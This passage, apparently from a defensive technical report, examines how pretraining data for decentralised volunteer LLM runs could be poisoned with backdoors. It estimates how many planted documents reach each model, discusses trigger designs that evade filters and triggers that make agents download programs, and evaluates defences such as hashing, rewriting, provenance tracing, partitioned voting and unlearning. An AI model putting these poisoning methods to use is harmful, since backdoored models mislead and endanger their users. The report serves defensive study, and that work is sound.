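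Templar-1B and Pluralis-8B were trained only on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from FineWeb. Lidin and colleagues trained Templar-1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters, to test Gauntlet. Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, with Agora between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues put FineWeb at 15 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu at 1.3 trillion, or about 9% of FineWeb. A planted page has to pass one more filter to get into FineWeb-Edu, but if it does, it makes up a larger share of the data.

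Covenant-72B, trained by the team behind Templar-1B, took about 1.09 trillion of its 1.1 trillion tokens from DCLM. The remaining 14.2 billion came from a separate mixture that the operator saved for the end of training.

### The last part of a run

Many operators finish pretraining with an annealing phase, in which they lower the learning rate and switch to text they consider better. Pinning the corpus at the start of the run covers this text only if the operator has already chosen it.

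By step 74,700 of INTELLECT-1, the model predicted code much better than ordinary text, so Prime Intellect changed the data mixture to give more weight to datasets on which the loss was still high. Reweighting whole datasets this way hardly affects a few hundred poisoned documents, but reweighting single documents could favour some kinds of poison. For example, a text made of random tokens, like the poison in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, has a very high loss because it is unpredictable.

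For the annealing phase of Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues give these approximate shares:

- 27% instruction data
- 25% ordinary web text, included so that the model would not forget what it had learned in the main phase
- 20% synthetic web text
- 15% code
- 13% mathematics

They do not name the datasets. The annealing phase made up only 1.3% of the run's tokens, but poison could be much denser in it. Suppose the annealing mixture contained 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each. They would make up 0.0018% of its tokens, nearly 80 times their share of the whole run. At the run's average participation, the phase would last about 71 rounds, or 25 hours, so three or four poisoned documents would come up in every round, compared with one about every 22 rounds if they were spread over the whole run. Much less clean text would also follow them, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues,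 further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. It is unknown how much a short final phase would strengthen one.

After pretraining, both operators fine-tuned their models outside the volunteer network, so the checks on peers did not apply. Lidin and colleagues used about 14.8 billion tokens, partly from open collections of conversations and instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues list 14 datasets for INTELLECT-1, some from large organisations such as Microsoft and others from individuals or small projects with accounts on Hugging Face. If such an account closes, a stranger may be able to register its name, as Unit 42's researchers showed for models. Poisoning a model also takes much less data in fine-tuning than in pretraining, and about 30 examples were enough in one experiment by Souly and colleagues.

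### Who prepares the copy

The operators of the later runs all had to mix public datasets, shuffle them, cut them into suitable pieces or convert them to another form before peers could start training.

Borzunov and colleagues changed the data the most. They ran every picture through VQGAN, a neural network that compresses images by replacing each block of about 8 by 8 pixels with a number that refers to one of 8,192 entries in a codebook. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers of 13 bits each, or about 1.7 kilobytes. The organisers uploaded these codes and the captions to Hugging Face, and volunteers streamed them from there. This took about one-eighteenth of the bandwidth needed to stream the original pictures.

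The conversion also limited the split-view attack. Volunteers never contacted the websites in LAION-400M, so a new owner of a lapsed domain could not have sent them a different picture during the run. But if a picture had changed before the organisers downloaded it, every volunteer would have received the codes of the changed picture. The filter for unsuitable pictures might not have caught it. If the organisers used the labels that came with the list, a swapped picture would have kept the original's label.

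An outsider could hardly have checked the codes later, because that would have meant downloading the pictures again and running the same network on them. By August 2022, about 45% of the pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably.

Prime Intellect shuffled the text for INTELLECT-1 because some public shards contain related documents. It read 12 streams at once, picked documents from them at random and wrote them into new shards. If each stream ran through its part of the corpus in order, this mixed only documents that were read at about the same time. A block of 1,000 poisoned documents in one stream would then spread over roughly 12,000 documents in the new shards, and a peer could receive a stretch of text that was about 8% poisoned.

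Pluralis needed smaller shards, so it cut FineWeb-Edu's 1,630 into 10,080, each a shuffled mixture of the originals and about 129 million tokens long. The mixing spreads poison more thinly but makes a reported document harder to find. A document reported in shard 700 of the public release could be in almost any of the new shards, so Pluralis would need an index or a search through its copy. Its monitoring software recorded which shard each data-feeding program was reading and how far it had got, so after finding the document, Pluralis could estimate when the model trained on it.

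For Covenant-72B, the operator converted all the text to tokens in advance, partly to save peers the work.

Less is known about the copy used for Consilience. The Stack v2 consists of identifiers that point to files in an archive, so somebody had to download the code before any peer could train on it. Nous does not say who downloaded it or how.

### How the data reaches peers

Psyche, the network that trained Consilience, has a component called a data provider. According to Nous Research, the provider can be local, with each peer responsible for its own copy of the data, or a server that peers reach over HTTP or TCP. In either case, the run's random seed determines which data a peer uses. Nous does not say which kind Consilience used.

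Whether peers keep local copies of the corpus or read it from one server affects which changes a run can detect. If two peers keep local copies and one downloaded a newer version, document 5,000,000 may be a different text on each machine, and honest peers may look dishonest. If both use one server, their updates agree even if somebody has altered the text there.

In Covenant-72B, peers downloaded shards from object storage, a cloud service for large files, and fetched new ones in the background before they needed them. If somebody had replaced a shard halfway through the run, some peers would have used the old file and others the new one. Gauntlet would probably not have detected the difference, because a shard with one added document is still almost the same text.

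Templar-1B had even looser control over its data, because participants could adapt the training script and process extra text. The standard workload was 120 billion tokens (15 peers per round, 20,000 rounds and 400,000 tokens per peer in each round), and Lidin and colleagues estimate that peers processed 100 to 200 billion. Peers may therefore have trained on as much as 80 billion extra tokens. Much of the extra text was probably also FineWeb-Edu, because the validator tested updates on that dataset, but nobody could confirm this. Even if the operator had pinned FineWeb-Edu perfectly, the hashes would not have covered text that peers added themselves.

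Contributors to Pluralis-8B received no shards. In Agora, programs called trainers read the text and send it through the model, one stage at a time. A trainer holds no parameters and needs no GPU. Each trainer worked through three shards. About 1,290 trainers fed the model over the whole run, with 745 active at a time once the run had settled.

Avraham and colleagues never state outright who ran the trainers, but the evidence suggests that Pluralis did. Contributors had to bring a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which a trainer would not use. Pluralis's deployment software started new trainers when the old ones ran out of text, and the monitoring system accepted progress reports only from authorised trainers. Pluralis's machines ran the first of the model's seven stages, where the text enters, and the last, which compares the model's predictions with the next tokens. Contributors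 could join only the five in between.

In this design, contributors cannot replace the text because they never handle it, but a malicious contributor could still send false activations or parameters. However, all participants depend on Pluralis for the data. The company alone chose the training text, although anyone who met the hardware requirements could apply to join the run.

### Who can read the text

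Some volunteers might provide an extra check by searching their shards for poison, but whether they can depends on the form in which they receive the data.

In the Bengali run, the program on each volunteer's machine streamed in the text itself. In Borzunov and colleagues' run, volunteers could decompress the captions and read them, but to see the pictures they would have had to turn the codes back into images with VQGAN, which gives a close but imperfect copy.

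Covenant-72B's shards stored text as numbers, which the operator produced with the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 3 models. Anybody can download that tokenizer, so a peer could have written a short program to convert a shard back to text and search it for phrases or unusual patterns. At least 70 participants contributed updates, so several could have inspected the data independently, but none had a reason to because Gauntlet rewarded only useful updates.

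Pluralis-8B is harder to judge. Contributors received activations, not words or token numbers as such. But the way Agora compresses activations may have let them recover the text. A full activation has 5,120 numbers per token. To send fewer, a stage first subtracts two parts that the receiver can add back, and then compresses what is left to about 51 numbers:

sent values = (X − P − T)·U

Here X holds the activations, P the part that depends only on a token's position, T the fixed part of the tokens' embeddings and U the compression matrix. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, and different tokens normally have different embeddings. Avraham and colleagues write that the sender and the receiver both have T. If T differs from token to token, a contributor's machine could match each row of T to the vocabulary and read the passage. The researchers do not discuss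 this possibility, which is inferred from the formula and not confirmed for the run.

Prime Intellect allowed the widest scrutiny by releasing INTELLECT-1's pretraining data along with the model, so outsiders can search the text, even years later.

### Versions and changes during a run

Published accounts of the five runs since 2024 name datasets but give no hash or commit identifier for them, so readers of these accounts cannot tell which version of FineWeb-Edu or DCLM a model was trained on. The operators may still have pinned their data, since a run's code could request an exact version.

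The operators use cryptography elsewhere. Psyche's peers identify each other's results by their hashes. Agora gives every admitted machine a signed credential and checks that its software is unmodified. An operator could protect the data in a similar way with little extra effort. Psyche's on-chain program already stores facts about each run, and the root hash of a corpus would add only 32 bytes.

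An outsider without the original shuffle seed could still check much of a reshuffled copy by hashing each document in the public release and looking for documents in the copy whose hashes don't match any of these. For FineWeb-Edu, at about 1,000 tokens per document, the list of hashes would have 1.3 billion entries and take up about 42 gigabytes. This check could reveal a document that somebody had added while preparing INTELLECT-1's data, provided that the preparation had not altered the text of the others. It would not reveal poison already in the release.

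Who can change the data during a run depends mostly on how peers receive it. Prime Intellect changed INTELLECT-1's data mixture openly and for ordinary reasons. The operator of Covenant-72B controlled the stored shards, and Pluralis controlled both the shards and the trainers. An intruder with access to either operator's storage could also have changed the data. In Templar-1B, any participant could change its own data without permission, though only its own update would reflect the change.

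### One release, several models

Several groups organised the seven runs, but the runs all drew on a small pool of text. INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Templar-1B and Pluralis-8B used FineWeb or selections from it. DCLM supplied nearly all of Covenant-72B's training data and part of INTELLECT-1's. FineWeb, DCLM, OSCAR and LAION-400M all derive from Common Crawl, so each of the seven models trained on material from its crawls.

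In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research describes a series of smaller experiments to find the best data mixture for its next large model. The data includes FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, a selection of FineWeb-2, text from PDF files, educational code and mathematical pages from Common Crawl. In October 2025, the Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face page listed 13 models, including six experimental 4-billion-parameter models whose names indicate their data. Five of the six names include FineWeb-Edu and five include DCLM.

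A poisoned document in a shared corpus may not reach every model, because a run may stop long before it has used all the text. Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into FineWeb-Edu, and therefore into FineWeb. The table shows an estimate of how many each run would have trained on if it took an even sample of its corpus and used no document twice. Token counts also vary a little between tokenizers, which makes the estimates slightly less exact.

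| Run | Text used | Share of the corpus | Poisoned documents that reach the model | Documents to plant for 250 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 600 billion of 1.3 trillion tokens | 46% | 115 | 540 |
| Pluralis-8B | 500 billion of 1.3 trillion tokens | 38% | 96 | 650 |
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion of 1.3 trillion tokens | 8–15% | 19–38 | 1,600–3,300 |
| Consilience | 0.88 trillion of 14 trillion tokens | 6% | 16 | 4,000 |

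None of the four models would have received 250 documents, the number that reliably produced a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. INTELLECT-1 would have received slightly more than the 100 that failed there. Short runs on large corpora therefore have some protection, but it is weak, because about 4,000 documents in FineWeb-Edu, out of more than a billion, would have put roughly 250 or more into each of these models. The attacker would not have needed to know about any of the runs in advance.

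INTELLECT-1 was trained on FineWeb, its subset FineWeb-Edu, and DCLM-baseline, so the same page could also appear in the run three times unless Prime Intellect removed duplicates between the datasets. Jaghouar and colleagues do not mention whether it did.

Sharing a corpus also has advantages. More researchers look for problems in popular datasets, and if one of them finds a poisoned document in FineWeb, everyone who used it can be warned. Nous's small experiments could also help trace an odd behaviour to its source. If the behaviour appeared in the five models trained with FineWeb-Edu but not in the one trained on DCLM alone, FineWeb-Edu would be the first place to look. If the behaviour was a backdoor, the tester would still have to know the trigger.

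A warning does not remove poisoned documents from existing copies. If the makers of FineWeb deleted a poisoned document, it would stay in INTELLECT-1's released data and in Pluralis's 10,080 shards until the owners of each copy found it in their differently shuffled files and deleted it too. Models already trained on the document would not change.

### The runs side by side

In the table, "not documented" means the published account of a run doesn't specify the detail, though its code or dataset pages may. The last column is mostly inferred from how the data was delivered.

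| Run | Public datasets | Who prepared the copy | How peers received it | Which participants could read it | Hash or version of the data | Who could change it during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali model (2021) | Wikipedia, OSCAR | Not documented | Streamed during training | Volunteers | Not documented | Whoever controlled the hosted datasets |
| *Training Transformers Together* (2022) | First 100 million pairs of LAION-400M, minus about 10% | The organisers | Streamed from Hugging Face as compressed picture codes and captions | Volunteers, who would have to decode the pictures | Not documented | Whoever controlled the files on Hugging Face |
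| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb, StackV1-popular, DCLM-baseline, OpenWebMath | Prime Intellect | Not documented | Approved participants; the public after release | Not documented | Prime Intellect, which changed the mixture about 80% of the way through |
| Consilience (2025) | FineWeb, FineWeb-2, The Stack v2 | Not documented | Local copies, HTTP or TCP; choice not documented | Approved participants | Not documented | Each peer for a local copy; the server's owner otherwise |
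| Templar-1B (2025) | FineWeb-Edu, plus any text that peers added | Not documented | Not documented | Peers | Not documented | Each peer for its own training; control of the shared copy not documented |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | DCLM, then a final mixture of unnamed datasets | The operator | Downloaded as tokenized shards from object storage | Peers, after converting tokens to text | Not documented | The operator, or anybody with access to its storage |
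| Pluralis-8B (2026) | FineWeb-Edu | Pluralis | Contributors received activations; trainers, almost certainly run by Pluralis, streamed the shards | Pluralis; for contributors, not documented | Not documented | Pluralis, or anybody with access to its storage |

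## Screening a corpus and limiting what one document can do

Checking hashes doesn't detect poison that was already in a corpus when somebody computed the hashes. To deal with it, corpus compilers and training operators have to judge the text or its source, or train in a way that limits how much a few documents can affect the model.

### Waiting before text is accepted

To defend against edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order and waiting a day for editors' corrections. They estimated that random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles, but that figure is an average. The chance that the snapshot includes a bad edit is roughly the number of hours the edit stays online divided by 24, so an edit that goes unnoticed for 12 hours on a quiet article has a 50% chance of being included. An attacker with several accounts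 could also restore the edit three times. If each of the four versions lasted 2.5 hours, the edit would be online for ten hours and have a 42% chance of being included.

Wikipedia should apply corrections only from trusted editors during a waiting period, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make small changes over time that pass human review but still affect a model.

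Ordinary websites have no such editors, but corpus compilers can compare copies of a page from different crawls. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages on which new comments have appeared since the last crawl. A stricter rule would hold back all new text until a second crawl found it. This would remove a planted comment that the site's owner deleted within a week, but not a page planted on a lapsed domain, because the domain's new owner can leave it online for months. The rule would also have delayed more than a third of the pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, because the crawler had never visited them before.

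### Agreement between websites

A corpus compiler could also apply the agreement rule suggested for captioned pictures to text, keeping a claim only if several independent websites make it. If 40 documents state that a certain file path requires a certain download command, and no other site makes that claim, the compiler could drop all 40, even if each is well written.

It is hard to tell which websites are independent, because a single owner can publish the same claim on hundreds of domains, as the Pravda network's operators do with propaganda. Carlini and colleagues compare this to reaching consensus in a blockchain, where a count of participants is unreliable if one person can pose as many. Requiring websites to agree also removes true facts that only one website has recorded, such as the opening year of a village school.

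### Checking where a page came from

A compiler can also judge a page by its source. Suppose Common Crawl has a gardening club's pages from 2019, and the registration record shows that somebody registered the domain again in 2022. The compiler could keep the 2019 pages and drop everything the crawler collected from the domain after the new registration.

This rule would drop good pages when a domain lapsed briefly and went back to its old owner, as two domains in the CC-3M image dataset did. It would also miss poisoned text on a new website, on a hacked one, or in a comment on a page whose owner never changed. Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

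Comments are easier to separate from the rest of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors remove them or filter them separately from the article, and that corpus compilers give less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through them, but it would also remove useful discussions and nearly all the content of forum pages.

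Website software is another place to intervene. Graf and colleagues found 84,429 pages with open comment forms, and 66,541 of them (79%) used WordPress. Many of these forms would be harder to abuse if WordPress required an account by default or limited how fast a visitor could post.

### Filtering and rewriting

Filters have to catch nearly all the poison, because a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. If an attacker gets 5,000 documents into a crawl and a filter removes 95% of them, 250 remain.

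False alarms are less of a problem when cleaning a corpus than when looking for an attacker. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one document in 1,000 in a corpus of 1.1 billion. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned documents, they are mixed in with 1.1 million harmless ones, too many for people to check. Whoever compiles the corpus can delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the text, but will not learn whether anybody attacked.

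Hu and colleagues explain why their poison would be hard to filter. A filter can look for speaker labels and other markers in documents that imitate a chat, but their more effective documents were ordinary prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix, with no fixed template. When the trigger was an ordinary file path, there was also no rare string to find.

Rewriting changes the wording of every document, whether or not it looks suspicious. Some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages to improve their quality, so Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison in documents that had passed the quality filters, split the text into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and asked GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

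| Planted text | Documents | What survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | The trigger in 6.7%, the answer in 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The rewriting model kept the meaning of a passage and dropped text that seemed meaningless. For 250 documents to survive rewriting, an attacker would need about 380 with a false preference but about 21,000 with gibberish. An ordinary file path might survive more often than an odd trigger because it is part of what the document is about, but Graf and colleagues did not test one. They also checked only the rewritten text and did not train models on it.

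Rewriting a corpus the size of Covenant-72B's would mean processing about 3.7 billion paragraphs. Like any step that uses a trained model, it would also make the corpus harder for outsiders to rebuild. If the operator also trained on the original pages, the poison in them would still reach the model.

Rewriting can fail even when the defender knows about the attack. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) tested eleven ways of cleaning a poisoned instruction-tuning dataset, including rewriting every answer, and none reliably removed the planted preference. Most of their datasets were entirely poison, and the effect depended on the poison's share, so the result is weaker evidence about a web corpus where poison is rare. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed the attack, but did worse when the planted preference appeared only after a passphrase.

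### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

If somebody notices strange behaviour in a trained model, a search of the corpus may find its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that compares a model's output with its entire training data, several trillion tokens, and shows the documents that contain the same passages word for word. This takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens. If an agent tried to download a program from an unfamiliar address, the search could list every training document that contained the address.

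Exact matching can fail when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale than a competing method. The changed names broke each passage into short pieces that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. An exact search also finds no match for gibberish output, though a tester who knows the trigger can search for that instead.

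Other methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, even if the example's wording differs from the model's output. In tests in *Daunce* (2025), the examples ranked most influential for a backdoored answer consistently included poisoned ones. The paper also applies the method to commercial OpenAI models without access to their parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that scores the individual words of a training example, which could help a defender find an unknown trigger phrase. The paper tries it on fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose backdoors worked in more than 99% of tests.

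The second method needs one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, for each training example. That is practical for a fine-tuning set, but for a pretraining corpus it could take nearly as much computation as the training itself.

The answer can also depend on the method. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested training sets in which some examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that didn't match. The best way to measure the model's behaviour depended on the kind of error and the method used to trace it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they want. In a volunteer run, that could mean blaming a particular website or dataset.

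*GRASP* (2026), which presents a method for pretraining data, advises against treating a high score as proof that one document caused a behaviour. It recommends reporting uncertainty and negative controls, for example checking whether a suspected document scores just as high for unrelated behaviours. All these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already seen, so they can't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried.

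### Separate models that vote

The defences so far depend on recognising poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead limit how much any training example can change, whether or not anybody recognises it as poison. Their method has three steps:

1. A program hashes each training example, divides the result by k and uses the remainder to assign the example to one of k groups.
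2. The trainer trains k separate models, each on one group only.
3. To answer a question, all k models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An added example goes into one group, so it can change only one model and one vote. The assignment has to depend on the example itself. If the program assigned examples by their position in a list, one new example at the top would shift all the others and could change every model.

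Suppose nine models classify a picture, and seven vote "rose" and two vote "tulip". An attacker who plants two examples can change at most two votes, which gives 5 to 4, and "rose" still wins. With three planted examples the result could be 4 to 5. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer cannot change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

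which is (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5, or 2, in this case. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because its hash also changes and it may move from one model's group to another's. The guarantee therefore covers only one altered example here. It can never exceed k/2, the value when all the models agree.

The guarantee holds even if a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

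The drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on two sets of pictures, 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The last column shows how many pictures could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing correct answers for half of the test pictures.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
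|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote is wrong more than half the time |

Models can learn digits from a few dozen pictures, so adding models increased the protection. The photographs were harder to learn, and adding models weakened each one so much that the protection fell.

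Later work has improved the method without removing this drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several models in a planned pattern and gets a stronger guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible protection when each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) says that users may have to store and run thousands of models for every prediction.

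### Voting on text

Written answers are harder to protect than labels because each token a model writes affects the tokens that follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address this by having all the models vote on each token before any of them writes the next, or by having them vote on whole phrases. Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish a guarantee that an answer won't change from a guarantee that it won't become harmful. The second guarantee is often easier to make because it allows harmless rewordings.

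In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of agents using tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test question, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool won the vote among the models. The winning tool was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3, although 500 GPUs could run the models in parallel.

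Voting among much smaller groups of models also helped against a real attack. When 10% of a preference dataset was poisoned, a single model mentioned the attacker's chosen subject in up to 48.9% of cases. A vote of 20 models reduced this to at most 5.7% for every model and subject tested.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from that model's web corpus could appear in all of them and win the vote unanimously. A guarantee against poison in the corpus would require pretraining the models separately.

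### Why volunteer runs lose the guarantee

A volunteer run also uses a hash to divide data among machines, but it averages the peers' updates after each round and gives every peer the result. If peer 12 trains on a poisoned document in round 300, all the peers start round 301 from parameters that the document has affected. In Levine and Feizi's method, the document would affect only the model trained on it.

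To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to run several separate training runs that never exchange updates. The table below applies this to Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens, with model sizes based on the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

| Separate models | Tokens for each | Suitable size of each | Most planted documents the guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 367 billion | 18 billion parameters | 1 |
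| 20 | 55 billion | 2.8 billion | 10 |
| 500 | 2.2 billion | 110 million | 250 |

A guarantee against 250 documents would therefore require 500 tiny models to agree unanimously, and together they would probably write much worse than one large model. Making each of them as capable as Covenant-72B would take about 500 times as much text and computation.

A few large models might still help in practice, because one document rarely controls a model. If three models split 250 poisoned documents evenly, each would receive about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who knew the hash function could aim documents at two of the three groups, so the operator should mix into the hash a random number drawn only after fixing the corpus. Even then, an attacker could plant more documents. Each answer would also take three times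 as much computation as one from a single model of the same size.

Training three separate models would also divide the volunteers. Covenant-72B had about 17 contributing peers per round, which would leave five or six for each.

### Who could screen a volunteer run's data

The operator can screen the text before anybody trains on it, using whatever filters and source records it has. But the peers then depend on one group to do this well and honestly.

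The operator could publish the finished copy of the corpus some weeks before the run, a waiting period like the one proposed for Wikipedia, so that outside reviewers could check its work. Reviewers could search for repeated phrases, compare the copy with public releases, and report suspicious documents. They could not read everything, since even a million documents is less than 0.1% of a corpus of 1.1 billion.

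Peers could continue the search during training, but none of them can safely delete a document alone, because the checks would treat the omission as a fault. A shared exclusion list would solve this. The operator would publish the hashes of the excluded documents and the round from which every peer and validator would skip them.

Suppose the list excludes a document in shard 4,183 starting in round 3,000. A peer assigned that shard in round 3,100 leaves the document out, and so does a validator that repeats the work, so their results can still match. If validators score peers by loss, they also leave the document out of their test samples, so a peer that trained on the poison no longer gets a higher score for having learned it. Everyone has to fill the gap in the same way, for example by moving the next document up, or their batches will differ. The hashes for a million excluded documents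 would take up only 32 megabytes.

The list also lets whoever controls it censor the corpus, and an attacker could report harmless documents to get them removed. A run could therefore require several reviewers to approve each entry and record their reason. Publishing the full text of suspected documents would make the decisions easier to check, but *GRASP* warns that releasing influential examples can expose private or copyrighted text. If the run publishes only hashes, anyone who has the corpus can still look up what the list removed.

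This kind of exclusion list is a proposal based on how the checks work. Nobody appears to have tested one in a volunteer run.

### Poison found during a run

An exclusion list stops further training on a document but does not undo earlier training. If the corpus has a fixed version, an operator with saved checkpoints can return to one from before the model trained on the poisoned document. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 72-billion-parameter model takes 144 gigabytes, so saving one a day for 80 days, about the length of Covenant-72B's run, would take about 12 terabytes.

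How much training the operator loses depends on where in the data the poison was. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over the 80 days, and the operator finds them on day 48. The model probably trained on the first one within eight hours, so going back to a clean checkpoint would mean repeating almost all 48 days. If the poison was only in the final annealing mixture, the operator would lose at most about 25 hours.

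Going back to day 32, when the model had been trained on only about 100 of the documents, and repeating 16 days of training without the rest would take less compute. This would be risky, because the finding that 100 documents were too few comes from a single kind of backdoor in smaller models. Graf and colleagues note that removing poison may require retraining from scratch, which is the safest option but takes the most compute.

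The operator could also continue training on clean data and hope that the effect fades. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, one backdoor faded faster at first than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early drop would not reliably show how long the operator had to wait. Tuning after pretraining is no more dependable unless the operator knows which behaviour to train against.

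Another approach is to reverse the training on the documents that somebody has found. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarise text. It first looks for training examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, on the assumption that effective poison must have one. It then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on those examples:

θ′ = θ + α·g_poison

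This is the ordinary training rule with the sign reversed. It does not exactly restore the old parameters, because the poison also influenced every later step. Too much reversal could damage other abilities that use the same parameters. The method was designed for models poisoned during fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a few reversed steps could remove a backdoor acquired early in pretraining.

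People who use a model that may still contain a backdoor can limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with few permissions, checking commands before they execute, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. A backdoor that downloads a program has to issue a command, so checking commands can work even if nobody has found the trigger or the poisoned documents. It would not stop a model from favouring one product over another in an ordinary answer.
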